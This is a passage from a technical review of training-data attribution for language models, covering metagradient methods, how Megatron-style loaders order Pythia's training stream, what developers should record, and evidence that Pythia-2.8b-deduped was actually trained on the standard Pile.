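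MAGIC's predictions were also close to the measured losses in absolute terms. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC to plot them on the same graph. The test somewhat favours MAGIC, because it concerns a single model with a fixed starting point and data order, which the other two methods don't take into account.

Deng and colleagues attribute most of the error that remained after correcting for AdamW to the first-order approximation, but some of it probably comes from AdamW-influence replacing the true curvature with an average of $gg^\top$. Their measurements don't separate these two sources of error, and MAGIC, which is also a first-order method, predicts the effects of small removals almost perfectly. Comparing the two methods can't show how much of the error comes from the curvature, because the experiments used different models and different kinds of removal,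 and MAGIC benefited from smooth training.

In a separate test of metagradients, Engstrom and colleagues used them to alter a small fraction of CIFAR-10's training images so that the trained classifier would perform worse. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. The test changed the content of images rather than removing them, but it is good evidence that the derivatives identify changes that matter after retraining.

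Smoothness remains the main obstacle to using MAGIC on pretraining. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary training steps are often enough to make the rest of the run smooth, so they suggest treating the resulting model as the starting point. The data from those first steps is then not scored. Both of their language-model experiments started from a pretrained model, and full-run MAGIC can fail on language models trained from scratch.

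### Many queries from a few replays

A metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and MAGIC needs one for every query. For a single test image, Ilyas and Engstrom ran MAGIC in 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took at least 20 times as long. But MAGIC's running time rises in proportion to the number of queries, while that of the other two hardly changes.

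Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this cost by using the fact that differentiation is linear. Write $Y_q$ for the list of metagradients for query $q$, with one entry per training example. For any numbers $c_q$, a single replay of the combined query $\sum_q c_qf_q$ gives

$$\nabla_w\sum_q c_q F_q=\sum_q c_q Y_q$$

One replay gives the exact metagradient of the average loss over 500 prompts. Getting separate scores for all 500 prompts is harder, because the combined result doesn't show how much each prompt contributed.

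Chen and colleagues estimate the separate scores from a smaller number of well-chosen combinations. After each replay, they carry the measured pattern of weights forward through training to find how strongly each query responds to it. They can then calculate the part of each $Y_q$ that the patterns measured so far can explain. If the queries depend on the training data in similar ways, a few patterns can explain most of their scores.

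The best combinations depend on the goal. Their MAGE method aims to reproduce the full set of scores, so queries with large influences matter most. Their SPELL method treats all queries equally, which suits the linear datamodeling score. The table gives this score for 500 queries after removing 1% of the data, for ResNet-9 and for a language model of 92 million parameters fine-tuned on short stories. For the rows on separate queries, the researchers ran one replay for each of 50 or 100 queries and used the resulting patterns to estimate the rest.

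| Replays | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50, separate queries | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 50, chosen by SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, separate queries | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 100, chosen by SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500, one per query (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 1.00 |

SPELL gets more from the same number of replays, but a tenth of the computation still yields less than half of MAGIC's accuracy. For explaining only a few behaviours, a full replay for each is the better choice. SPELL is more useful for roughly comparing hundreds of queries, when a separate replay for each would take too much computation.

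## What the training stream consists of, and what each method needs from it

MAGIC and the other methods that replay a training run need the exact batches in their original order. The corpus alone doesn't provide these, because the training software shuffles the documents, joins them, cuts them into training sequences and shuffles the sequences. The result depends on the tokenised files, a random seed and several settings, so two runs on the same corpus can have different training streams.

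### From documents to batches

EleutherAI trained Pythia with GPT-NeoX, its adaptation of NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, and the two libraries prepare data in much the same way. NVIDIA's *datasets package*, the documentation for Megatron's data loader, describes two files. The data file, with a name ending in .bin, holds the token numbers of all the documents end to end. The index file, ending in .idx, gives each document's length and the byte at which it starts. Neither file determines the order of training. For that, the loader builds an index map out of three lists:

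1. The document index lists the documents in random order.
2. The sample index marks where each training sequence begins, as a position in the document index and a number of tokens to skip.
3. The shuffle index lists the training sequences in random order.

Suppose a corpus has four documents, A to D, with 5, 3, 6 and 4 tokens, and training sequences are 4 tokens long. If the first shuffle gives the order C, A, D, B, joining and cutting the documents gives four sequences:

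| Sequence | Tokens the loader reads | Start in the sample index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C1 C2 C3 C4 C5 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | C5 C6 A1 A2 A3 | (0, 4) |
| 2 | A3 A4 A5 D1 D2 | (1, 2) |
| 3 | D2 D3 D4 B1 B2 | (2, 1) |

Positions count from 0, so (1, 2) is the third token of the second document in the shuffled order, which is A. The loader reads five tokens for a sequence of four because the model predicts the next token at each position. The first four tokens are the input and the last four are the correct answers. Neighbouring sequences therefore share a token, which is an answer in one and an input in the next. The last token, B3, goes unused.

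If the second shuffle gives the order 2, 0, 3, 1 and each batch holds two sequences, the first step uses sequences 2 and 0, and the second uses 3 and 1. Document D appears in both steps. The same happens to long documents in real runs. A book of 100,000 tokens fills about 49 Pythia sequences, which the second shuffle scatters over the whole run, so the book's trajectory score has to add up effects from many steps.

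The seed alone is not enough to recover this order. In EleutherAI's *gpt2_dataset.py* (2024), a version of the GPT-NeoX loader, one random number generator produces both shuffles. Removing a single document changes the first shuffle and the number of random values it uses, so the second shuffle changes too.

The packing setting also affects what each sequence contains. By default, the loader cuts documents wherever a sequence fills up. It can also start a new sequence whenever the next document wouldn't fit, or give every document its own sequence. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the default would put a 1,500-token document and the start of a 900-token document in one sequence, and the rest of the second document in the next. Either alternative would give each document its own sequence and pad the remaining space.

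When training needs more than one pass over the corpus, the loader repeats the list of documents and shuffles all the copies together. In NVIDIA's example of three passes over five documents, the order begins with document 8 twice in a row. The run therefore has no boundary between one pass and the next, and only the index map shows when the model saw each copy.

### The Pythia stream in numbers

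With the batch size and sequence length given earlier, the exact size of each Pythia stream is:

$$143{,}000\times1{,}024=146{,}432{,}000\ \text{sequences}$$

$$146{,}432{,}000\times2{,}048=299{,}892{,}736{,}000\ \text{tokens}$$

EleutherAI has released the stream as sequences that are already cut and in training order. Each sequence has 2,049 tokens, including an extra one for the last prediction, and each token takes two bytes, so the stream should take up 600,078,336,000 bytes. The download, *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*, consists of 20 files of 30 GB and one of 78.3 MB, which matches that total. Comparing sizes can reveal a missing or incomplete file, but it can't confirm that the sequences are in the right order.

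The accompanying index file is 1.76 GB, or 12 bytes per sequence. That is enough for a length and a starting position, but not for a list of the original documents. Anyone who wants to know which documents a sequence came from therefore has to search the Pile for its text or find the index map that produced the sequence.

The models did not train on all of the Pile. EleutherAI later trained PolyPythias, which repeat Pythia's training with different random seeds, and published their index maps as *Pile Preshuffled Seeds*. Each shuffle index is 649 MB. At four bytes per entry, it lists about 162 million sequences, which is one pass over the Pile. A run uses only the first 146.4 million, so each seed leaves out a different tenth or so of the sequences. Finding a passage in the Pile therefore doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it.

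### From a step to its sequences and back

If steps and sequences are both numbered from 0, step $t$ uses sequences $1{,}024t$ to $1{,}024t+1{,}023$. A sequence's step is its number divided by 1,024, rounded down. Sequence 100,000,000, for example, belongs to step 97,656 and begins 409.8 billion bytes into the stream, in the file numbered 13. Some sequences start in one file and end in the next, so it is best to join the files before reading them.

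The checkpoint for step 97,000 contains the parameters after steps 0 to 96,999, before step 97,000 itself has run. It is the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on sequence 100,000,000, and the checkpoint for step 98,000 is the first one saved afterwards. Between the two, the model trained on 1,024,000 sequences, or about 2.1 billion tokens.

EleutherAI's tool for viewing batches also multiplies the step number by 1,024. The relevant line of code, which appears in an error message a user posted on GitHub, fetches one sequence too many. A request for a single step would therefore return 1,025 sequences, the last of which belongs to the next step.

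With an index map and the original token files, the lookup takes two more stages. The shuffle index gives the number of the cut sequence, and the sample index gives its start and end. The same lookup in reverse finds the steps that used a particular document. In the small example, document D is at position 2 in the document index. Sequences 2 and 3 contain parts of it, and they are at positions 0 and 2 in the shuffle index. With two sequences per batch, these positions belong to steps 0 and 1.

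### What each method needs

The methods from the last two sections need different amounts of this information.

| Record of the training data | Record of the model | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | One checkpoint | Influence functions, TRAK, LoGra, TrackStar |
| Text with step numbers | Checkpoints from the whole run and the learning rates | TracIn at the checkpoints nearest to each sequence's own step |
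| Exact batches | Parameters at every step and the learning rates | SGD-influence, data value embedding |
| Exact batches | A full starting state, including the optimizer's averages, and deterministic code | AdamW-influence, MAGIC, repeating the run without one sequence |

SOURCE, which divides training into segments, falls between the first two rows. It needs several checkpoints and a record of which segment used each example, but not the exact step.

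The last row needs fewer saved states than the third because the software can recompute the missing ones, as REPLAY does. For a model trained with AdamW, it can't do this from a checkpoint that lacks the optimizer's averages, because they would restart from zero. With $\beta_2=0.95$, less than 1% of the old average of squared gradients should remain after a hundred steps, but by then the parameters already differ from those in the original run.

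Sometimes it is enough to know roughly when the model saw a sequence. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* by retraining the smallest deduplicated Pythia model over three intervals of a thousand steps and saving the parameters at every step. They compared scores computed at a sequence's exact step with scores that used only the checkpoints at either end of the interval. The rank correlation between the two was 0.59 for steps 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 for steps 10,000 to 11,000 and 0.95 for steps 100,000 to 101,000. Checkpoints a thousand steps apart are therefore a good substitute for the exact step's parameters late in training, when the parameters change slowly, but a poor one near the start.

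### Does position make a difference?

All this record-keeping is necessary because a sequence's effect depends on where it appears in training. The best evidence for this comes from Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They measured the loss of finished models on every training batch in its original order, and call the result a training re-evaluation curve. The curve has a valley where the model retained the data best, whereas it would be flat if the model retained all its training data equally well.

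They then tested whether the valley is the best place for useful data. They trained models of 610 million parameters on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mixture with more code. Ten runs each put the code mixture in a different tenth of training. In one set of runs, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its maximum after 70% of the steps. The best results on new code came from placing the mixture just before the fall, where the curve was lowest, rather than after it, where common practice would put the most valuable data. The lowest part of the curve was also the best place with two other learning-rate schedules.

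Weight decay explains much of the curve's shape, because each step multiplies every earlier update by $1-\eta\lambda$. The update at step $i$ therefore has the following weight in the final parameters:

$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

With a constant learning rate, an update fades to about 37% of its original size after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. If $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this takes 10,000 steps, and after 50,000 steps less than 1% is left. Bergsma and colleagues express this timescale as a fraction of the whole run:

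$$\tau=\frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}$$

Runs with the same learning-rate schedule and the same $\tau$ had curves of nearly the same shape, whether the researchers changed the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size. Changing AdamW's $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ made little difference. This is compatible with the evidence that attribution has to include the running averages. Those averages matter over tens to thousands of steps, while the curve describes the whole run.

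The weights $c_i$ alone would overestimate how well a model retains its early data. An early update may have suited parameters that later training then changed. Bergsma and colleagues allow for this by adding a factor for the fraction of training completed, $\hat t$, and predict the curve as

$$\hat{\mathcal L}(\hat t)=1-c(\hat t)^p\,\hat t^{\,m}$$

where they fit $p$ and $m$ to measured curves. This lets developers estimate the best position for their data before training. However, the formula describes average retention at each point in the run, so it can't give the effect of a single sequence on a particular query. The experiments also moved 5 billion tokens at a time.

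Nishida and colleagues asked how much each training sequence moved a model towards its final parameters $\theta^*$. For a whole batch, their measure is the reduction in squared distance:

$$\mathrm{Cont}(B_t)=\lVert\theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

They divided this among the sequences in the batch as if the optimizer were SGD, and applied it to 18 Pythia and PolyPythias runs. They sampled sequences that the model had received in each interval between checkpoints. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, while science and computing contributed more later. In the deduplicated 1.4-billion-parameter model, for most of the first 70,000 steps, at most about 1% of sequences moved the parameters away from their final values. Near the end of training, 8% to 10% did.

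Some of that late rise may have occurred because the parameters had less distance left to cover. Suppose one parameter must reach 1. An update of +0.5 starting from 0 reduces the squared distance by 0.75, but the same update starting from 0.9 overshoots and increases it by 0.15. Distance between parameters is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. When Nishida and colleagues used TracIn-style scores for the loss on particular subjects, they didn't consistently find the same shift from literature to science. Their results show that a type of text affects the parameters differently at different points in training, but not that literature should come first for any given ability. In the 160-million-parameter runs, the results varied slightly more when the data order changed than when the initial parameters did.

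The same example can also help at one stage of training and harm at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, using a small linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds. The dog example helped it learn about the sparrow in the first stage, because both are animals, but harmed that learning in the second, because the network then had to separate the two. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues also removed examples only during short periods, and removal had the largest effect in the period when their method gave the example its peak influence.

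They offer a theoretical reason for these peaks and sign changes. It uses the Bayesian influence function described earlier. When the model is about to learn something new, the probability distribution over parameters can be divided between an old kind of solution, $U$, and a new one, $V$. The covariance of the two losses then has an extra term:

$$\pi_U\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})$$

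$\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ are the probabilities of the two solutions, and the $\mu$ terms are the average losses on examples $i$ and $j$ under each solution. If the new solution lowers one loss by 2 and the other by 1, the term is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal and 0.095 when they are 95% and 5%, so it peaks during the change from the old solution to the new one. If the new solution lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative, which can reverse the sign of the influence.

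The theory treats training as Bayesian learning, which is only an idealisation of what an optimizer does. Lee and colleagues also report sudden changes in influence in language models, for example for tokens that mark structural boundaries in a text. These changes suggest that the effect isn't limited to small networks, but they don't show how many ordinary training sequences change from helpful to harmful.

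In Pythia, a sequence's position in the training data made no detectable difference to how likely the model was to memorise it. This is compatible with the placement experiments, because memorising a passage word for word is a much narrower outcome than predicting new code well. So a researcher studying memorisation may lose less by ignoring the order than one studying how an ability developed.

### What open projects record

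There are three ways to preserve a training stream: store all the sequences in order, an index map for a separate token file, or the settings and code needed to regenerate the order. The first takes the most space but is the least prone to error.

| Project | What preserves the order | How to recover a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The sequences themselves, in training order | Read 1,024 consecutive sequences |
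| PolyPythias | A separate index map for each seed | Apply the map to the original token files |
| OLMo-core | A saved list of sequence numbers, with the seed and a record of progress | Apply the list to the same data sources |
| Levanter | A tokenised copy of the data, with shuffle settings and code | Recompute the order and go to the batch |

Pythia has the most convenient record for attribution. Besides the checkpoints, Biderman and colleagues provide tools to rebuild the batches. In an early version of the project's instructions, EleutherAI advised users to download the tokenised files instead of tokenising the Pile again, to preserve the data order.

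The index map for one PolyPythias seed consists of three files totalling about 2.8 GB, whereas another copy of the full stream would take 600 GB. The map only works with the right token files, and EleutherAI's instructions appear to name the wrong ones. They tell users to download one of the streams that are already cut into sequences and shuffled, but the maps list about 210 million documents, while the shuffled standard stream contains 146 million sequences. The maps seem to be meant for the original tokenised Pile, whose index file is in the same download.

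The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo-core, a training library for OLMo. Its *Source code for olmo_core.data.composable.data_loader* shows that the loader writes the order of the sequences to a file. The loader's saved state includes the seed, the epoch, the number of batches and tokens processed, and a fingerprint of each data source. If the fingerprint of an existing source has changed, the loader will not resume training, which protects against accidentally continuing with different data. Because the batch size can change during a run, locating sequences by the number of tokens processed is safer than multiplying the step number by a fixed batch size, which can give the wrong sequences.

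Levanter, another open-source training library, is designed to produce the same batches in the same order on any number of machines. According to its *Data Loader Design*, it can shuffle with a formula that calculates the position of any sequence, so it doesn't need to store the whole order. When it mixes several sources, it takes a fixed number of sequences from each one for every batch. The record of the training order is therefore very small, but if the formula later changes, reproducing the old order could require the original code.

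TokenSmith (Khan, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is a useful tool for reading such streams when the data is in Megatron's format. It works with Megatron-LM, GPT-NeoX and NVIDIA's NeMo, and can support related software, such as the version of Megatron that the open-model project LLM360 used for its K2 model. To trace a model's training, TokenSmith also needs the token files and the order that the run used.

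A researcher can give TokenSmith a step number and see the text of the batch used at that step. This is useful for reading high-scoring sequences or checking what a model received just before its loss suddenly rose. TokenSmith can also search for exact phrases, take samples according to the user's rules, convert ordinary text files to Megatron's format and export selected sequences.

TokenSmith's editing function is particularly useful for attribution because it changes the tokenised data directly. Removing a passage from the original text means tokenising the corpus again, which can take more than a day for 500 billion tokens and may change the order of everything else. If a TokenSmith edit replaces each token with another one, the length stays the same and all the other sequences keep their text and position, so the experiment changes only the passage under study. Khan and colleagues made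 100 edits in less than half a second on a corpus of a million documents. The time hardly increased with the size of the corpus, though they didn't test it on anything as large as the Pile.

### What to save before training

Most of this information takes little effort to save during training and may be impossible to recover later. A developer who wants others to be able to attribute a model's behaviour should keep the following:

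- The tokenised files, with a hash of each one. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if even one byte does.
- The index maps, also with hashes. GPT-NeoX reuses an existing map if the file name matches. The name includes the sequence length and the seed, but nothing computed from the tokens, so the software could apply an old map to new data without warning.
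- The seeds for the initial parameters, the data order and any other random choices during training.
- The exact version of the code. Two changes to Megatron-LM in a repository at Oak Ridge National Laboratory show why. ORNL's copy includes one that can shuffle the last epoch separately, and ORNL also has a correction that shortens the shuffled list by one entry. Either can produce a different order from the same seed.
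- Every restart, repeated batch and skipped batch. If developers skip 200 batches at step 50,000, step 60,000 uses the sequences that the usual formula would assign to step 60,200.
- Any change to the data mixture, with the step at which it began. When NVIDIA's loader combines several sources, it takes each sequence from the source that is furthest behind its intended share, so even a small change in the proportions can alter the order from then on.
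- The loss and attention masks. OLMo-core can mark a sequence for exclusion if a short pattern repeats at least 32 times. Such a sequence may be in the batch without contributing to the gradient. Attention masks show whether tokens could use text from an earlier document in the same sequence.
- The learning rate, batch size and weight decay at every step, because a planned schedule may differ from the one that the run followed after an interruption.
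- The optimizer's state at several checkpoints. With four bytes per number, the parameters and AdamW's two averages take up 144 GB for a model of 12 billion parameters. Saving all of this at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints would take about 22 TB, but a few full states are enough if the code can reproduce the steps between them.
- The arrangement of the computing devices. This includes their type and number, and how the software divided each batch among them. In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, the number of smaller groups whose gradients the software added together before each update affected the accuracy of the reproduction most. The type of GPU mattered less. The average gradient should be the same in theory, but adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding.
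- The outputs that the model generated during reinforcement learning, along with their rewards. In this kind of training, the model learns from its own answers. The prompts alone can't restore them, because each answer depended on random sampling and on the model's parameters at that moment. Developers should save the answers as token numbers, since converting them to text and back can give different tokens, and record which version of the model produced each one.

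## Rebuilding the stream from a deduplicated or repackaged corpus

Researchers can often get all or most of the documents a model trained on, but not the files its data loader read. Rebuilding the training stream from those documents is difficult because a small change early in the preparation alters almost everything after it.

Suppose four documents, A to D, have 5, 7, 4 and 8 tokens. Joined in that order, they make 24 tokens, or four training sequences of 6 (ignoring the extra token each sequence needs for its last prediction). A deduplication program then deletes A.

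| Sequence | With A | Without A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1–A5, B1 | B1–B6 |
| 2 | B2–B7 | B7, C1–C4, D1 |
| 3 | C1–C4, D1, D2 | D2–D7 |
| 4 | D3–D8 | none (D8 is left over) |

The new data has 19 of the 24 tokens but none of the four sequences. Deleting a document moves every later boundary by that document's length, so the later sequences stay the same only if that length is a multiple of the sequence length. For Pythia's sequences of 2,048 tokens, the chance of this is about 1 in 2,048. Many tokens also appear in a different context. Originally the model predicted B3 from B2 alone, but without A, it can use B1 as well.

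Using the same random seed doesn't preserve the document order either. A common way to shuffle a list is to start from the end and swap each item with a randomly chosen item at or before its position. If the seed produces the random numbers 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, this puts the four documents in the order B, D, C, A. If A is removed, the same numbers give D, C, B, so the remaining three are in a different order too. With the Pile's roughly 210 million documents, the two orders would have almost nothing in common.

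### How a corpus comes to differ from the stream

A copy of the data can match the original in its tokens, its sequences or its order, and some studies don't need all three. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts how often each token occurs in Pythia's released stream, and any arrangement of the same tokens would give the same counts. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares different orders of training data but packs the documents only once, so all its models train on the same sequences. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict text, points out that two models have the same training order only if their documents are in the same order and packed into the same sequences.

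Deduplication changes all three. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* reports that the deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens. Some of the removed copies were probably deliberate, because the Pile's creators repeated certain sources. According to *The Pile* (2021), they drew documents at random, giving each source a weight equal to its number of documents times the number of passes they wanted over it. Someone who starts from the deduplicated version can't recover those proportions without the original.

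A smaller corpus also means more repetition. EleutherAI trained both versions of each Pythia model for the same number of steps, so the deduplicated models made about one and a half passes over their data, as *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) notes. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* puts the end of the first pass at about step 95,000 and adds that the second pass repeats the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences. But the deduplicated corpus's 207 billion tokens would last until about step 98,700, and the usual Megatron loader leaves no boundary between passes. Before relying on a boundary, a researcher should check the stream itself for repeated documents.

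Cleaning or tokenising the text again can change the data even when nobody removes a document. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), which describes a family of models from the chip company Cerebras, reports repairing corrupted characters in the Pile, tokenising it and shuffling it across all documents. This produced roughly 371 billion tokens, whereas the index maps for PolyPythias imply about 332 billion. An index map from one project would therefore be useless for the other, although both trained on the Pile.

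Missing end-of-document markers cause a similar problem. "Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles" cites a discussion in the Pythia code repository as evidence that the packed training data lacks these markers, which agrees with the bug report mentioned earlier. Standard preparation software would add one marker per document, so a rebuilt stream would be off by one token after the first document and two after the second. The missing markers also make it harder to see where documents begin and end.

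The released stream also lacks source labels, so you can't tell directly from it whether a high-scoring passage came from GitHub or a medical archive. Some later copies of the Pile are missing Books3 and other collections, which were removed after copyright complaints. Because the Pile mixes its sources, these copies have gaps throughout.

Checkpoint names can be misleading too. Biderman and colleagues trained the Pythia models twice, with slightly different settings, and called the first release "v0". For the v0 models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the checkpoint named step 1,000 holds the parameters after only 500 steps, because each step used twice as many tokens. Dividing a sequence number by 1,024 therefore gives the wrong step for these models.

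Repackaging can also preserve the training order. Pietro Lesci, who co-wrote "Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles", converted the deduplicated Pythia stream to a common table format and published it on Hugging Face under the username pietrolesci. Each row gives a sequence's number, its batch and its 2,049 tokens. Each of the 143 files holds 1,000 batches and is named after the first checkpoint saved after the model trained on them, so the file for step 1,000 holds batches 0 to 999. Users can therefore find the data between two checkpoints without any calculation, although the rows still lack document and source labels.

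Reading the original release incorrectly can undo this. The release stores blocks of 2,049 tokens, so software that treats it as continuous text and starts a new sequence every 2,048 tokens will be off by one token at the second sequence and by a whole sequence after two batches.

### What the repair costs

The cost depends mainly on whether anyone has kept the tokenised files. The table uses the Pile as an example.

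| Task | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Download a released stream | 600 GB of storage, and 13 hours at 100 megabits per second |
| Download the data for 1,000 steps | 4.2 GB at two bytes per token |
| Tokenise the whole Pile again | At least 16 hours |
| Build a phrase index | 1.4 TB of storage |
| Match every sequence to its documents | About 336 million searches |

The tokenising time is scaled down from Khan and colleagues' earlier estimate for 500 billion tokens. They also describe researchers who inserted random strings into groups of documents to study memorisation. The researchers retokenised the whole corpus for each version, although most of the text hadn't changed, and still couldn't keep the unchanged documents in the same order.

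Many projects need only a small part of the stream. In *Add full sequences (beyond the first 64 tokens)*, pietrolesci asked how to retrieve complete sequences without downloading and converting the entire release. The reply recommended running EleutherAI's batch viewer on only one piece of the token file. Users can also run queries online with Lesci's later format or any similar table.

Restoring the source labels takes more work. The software takes a run of perhaps 50 tokens from a sequence, finds it in the original documents and extends the match in both directions. The match probably stops at a document boundary, so this method can also locate boundaries where the marker is missing. The Pile's documents average about 1,580 tokens, so Pythia's 146 million sequences contain roughly 336 million pieces of documents. At ten milliseconds per search, matching them all would take 39 days on one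 processor core or about 15 hours on 64.

Attribution rarely requires a full match. The 500 highest-scoring sequences would contain only about 1,150 pieces, and the same software could search for them in 12 seconds once it had an index. Some pieces will match several documents, especially in the standard Pile, which deliberately repeats documents, so we may be certain of a piece's source without knowing the exact document.

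Anyone who writes new preparation code should compare its output with a surviving file from the original. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reports such a comparison between its own software, numbat, and an existing script run on the same documents. In the first file, all 200 million bytes of tokens were identical, but the headers differed in one field, where numbat recorded the vocabulary size and the script wrote zero. Hashes of the complete files would have differed because of that field, so it is better to compare the tokens separately.

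Staff time may well cost more than the computing. As a rough guess, an engineer who knows the training library might need a few days to set up and check a released stream, or several weeks if they have to recover the original settings. Even for a project as open as Pythia, the researcher discussed in the next section found two possible software environments and had to ask EleutherAI which one it had used.

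Developers can avoid nearly all this work by fixing the stream's contents and order before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate program that writes out every training sequence in its final order and records the source document of each span of tokens. The training software only reads these sequences. To add data during the run, the developers keep the part already used and rewrite the rest. An outsider with these files would have the order, packing and source labels without rebuilding anything.

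### The case of Pythia-2.8b-deduped

Even an official training stream may not match the model it is labelled for. EleutherAI's page for *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023) lists the deduplicated Pile as the model's training data. "Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles" (2024) left the 2.8-billion-parameter model out of its results because the checkpoints might not match the available data order.

Stronger evidence came from Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, who were looking for a way to show that one model derives from another. Their test uses the fact that models retain slightly more of the text they saw late in training. For each training text $x_i$, used at step $t_i$, they compare its probability under the model with its probability under an independent reference model, and compute the rank correlation with the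 training order:

$$\phi=\rho\Big(\big\{\log p_\theta(x_i)-\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_i)\big\}_i,\ \{t_i\}_i\Big)$$

The reference model removes much of the variation caused by some texts being easier to predict than others. If the model never trained in the claimed order, the correlation should be close to zero. The table gives the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong by chance, based on 100,000 excerpts of 64 tokens.

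| Model | Order of the standard Pile | Order of the deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B-deduped | 0.96 | $5.4\times10^{-23}$ |
| 2.8B | $5.1\times10^{-62}$ | 0.35 |
| 2.8B-deduped | $1.2\times10^{-60}$ | 0.91 |
| 2.8B-deduped, v0 | 0.73 | $3.3\times10^{-79}$ |
| 12B-deduped | 0.93 | $7.6\times10^{-158}$ |

The newer 2.8B-deduped model matches the standard order, unlike its v0 predecessor. Every other deduplicated model in the table matches the deduplicated order. Kuditipudi and colleagues concluded that the newer model was very probably trained on the standard Pile.

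*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* then tried to confirm this by repeating the start of training. This first required an intact copy of the model, which was harder to find than expected. EleutherAI had uploaded the 2.8-billion-parameter models in five generations, three of which contained corrupted files.

| Generation | Deduplicated model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No visible fault | No visible fault |
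| 3 | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from generations 1 and 2 | Same fault |
| 4 | No visible fault | All checkpoints are identical, and almost the same as the final deduplicated one |
| 5 | No visible fault | Some files have generation 4's fault, and others copy the deduplicated checkpoint for the same step |

If Kuditipudi and colleagues used the faulty generation 5 files, the rows for 2.8B and 2.8B-deduped in their statistical results describe nearly the same parameters, so their similar values aren't two separate findings. The copies alone don't show what went wrong. EleutherAI may have trained the deduplicated model on the wrong data or uploaded the standard model under both names.

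The author started from step 0 of the intact deduplicated model in generation 4, which avoids the problem of missing optimizer averages because they are zero at the start of training. From the same parameters, the author trained once on the standard stream and once on the deduplicated stream, then compared each result with the published checkpoint using cosine similarity and straight-line distance. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of parameters point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction.

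The original run used 64 GPUs, each of which computed its part of the gradient in a single pass. With only 8 or 16 GPUs, the software had to add up the gradients from several groups of sequences before each update, a procedure called gradient accumulation.

| GPUs | Groups per update | Similarity, standard | Similarity, deduplicated | Distance, standard | Distance, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
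| 16 A40 | 8 | 0.999994 | 0.999992 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 A40 | 16 | 0.999992 | 0.999990 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 A40 | 32 | 0.999984 | 0.999982 | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| 8 A100 | 8 | 0.999992 | 0.999990 | 2.69 | 3.01 |

The standard Pile came closer every time, but by a small margin. Hardware settings made a larger difference than the corpus did. Comparing the standard run from the third row with the deduplicated run from the first would have favoured the deduplicated Pile, so the two candidates have to run on the same hardware with the same settings.

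The first three rows fit the author's view that gradient accumulation matters most. The last row fits less well, because it halves the number of groups compared with the second row, yet the distances barely change. The first row also doubled the number of GPUs, which may explain part of its improvement. Changing the attention software or the versions of PyTorch and CUDA made almost no difference.

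As a control, the author repeated the test on the deduplicated 70-million-parameter model, which nobody suspected of having the wrong label.

| Step | Distance, deduplicated | Distance, standard | Extra distance with the standard Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0% |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 7% |
| 128 | 3.89 | 5.06 | 30% |
| 512 | 38.11 | 42.33 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 113.34 | 121.67 | 7% |

Here the deduplicated Pile came closer from step 32 onwards, as expected, and the cosine similarities show the same pattern. The absolute gap kept growing, but the relative gap was largest at step 128. By step 1,000, small numerical differences had probably grown enough to hide much of the effect of the data, so a longer replay isn't necessarily a better test.

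Another control shows that the method detects some differences better than others. Training the 70-million-parameter model to step 128 on the released deduplicated stream gave a distance of 3.93 in the stored order and 3.89 after the sequences were shuffled, although at most one of these orders can be right. Packing and shuffling the deduplicated Pile afresh gave 5.14, slightly worse than the standard Pile's 5.06. A small distance therefore doesn't prove that the order is right, and the corpus may be right even when the distance is large.

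The suspect model was also closer to the standard v0 model than to the other v0 model at every later checkpoint compared, with similarities of 0.456 and 0.418 at the final step. This is weak evidence because the training settings had changed between releases. At step 64,000, the two v0 models were more similar to each other than either was to the suspect model, even though they had trained on different data.

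The author calls the whole result "convincing but not conclusive evidence" that the model trained on the standard Pile. That seems right for the replays alone, but the correlation test relies on a different property of the model, and the two together leave little doubt that the published parameters came from the standard stream. Trajectory scores computed from the deduplicated stream would therefore have used batches the model never received.

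### Testing a claimed stream

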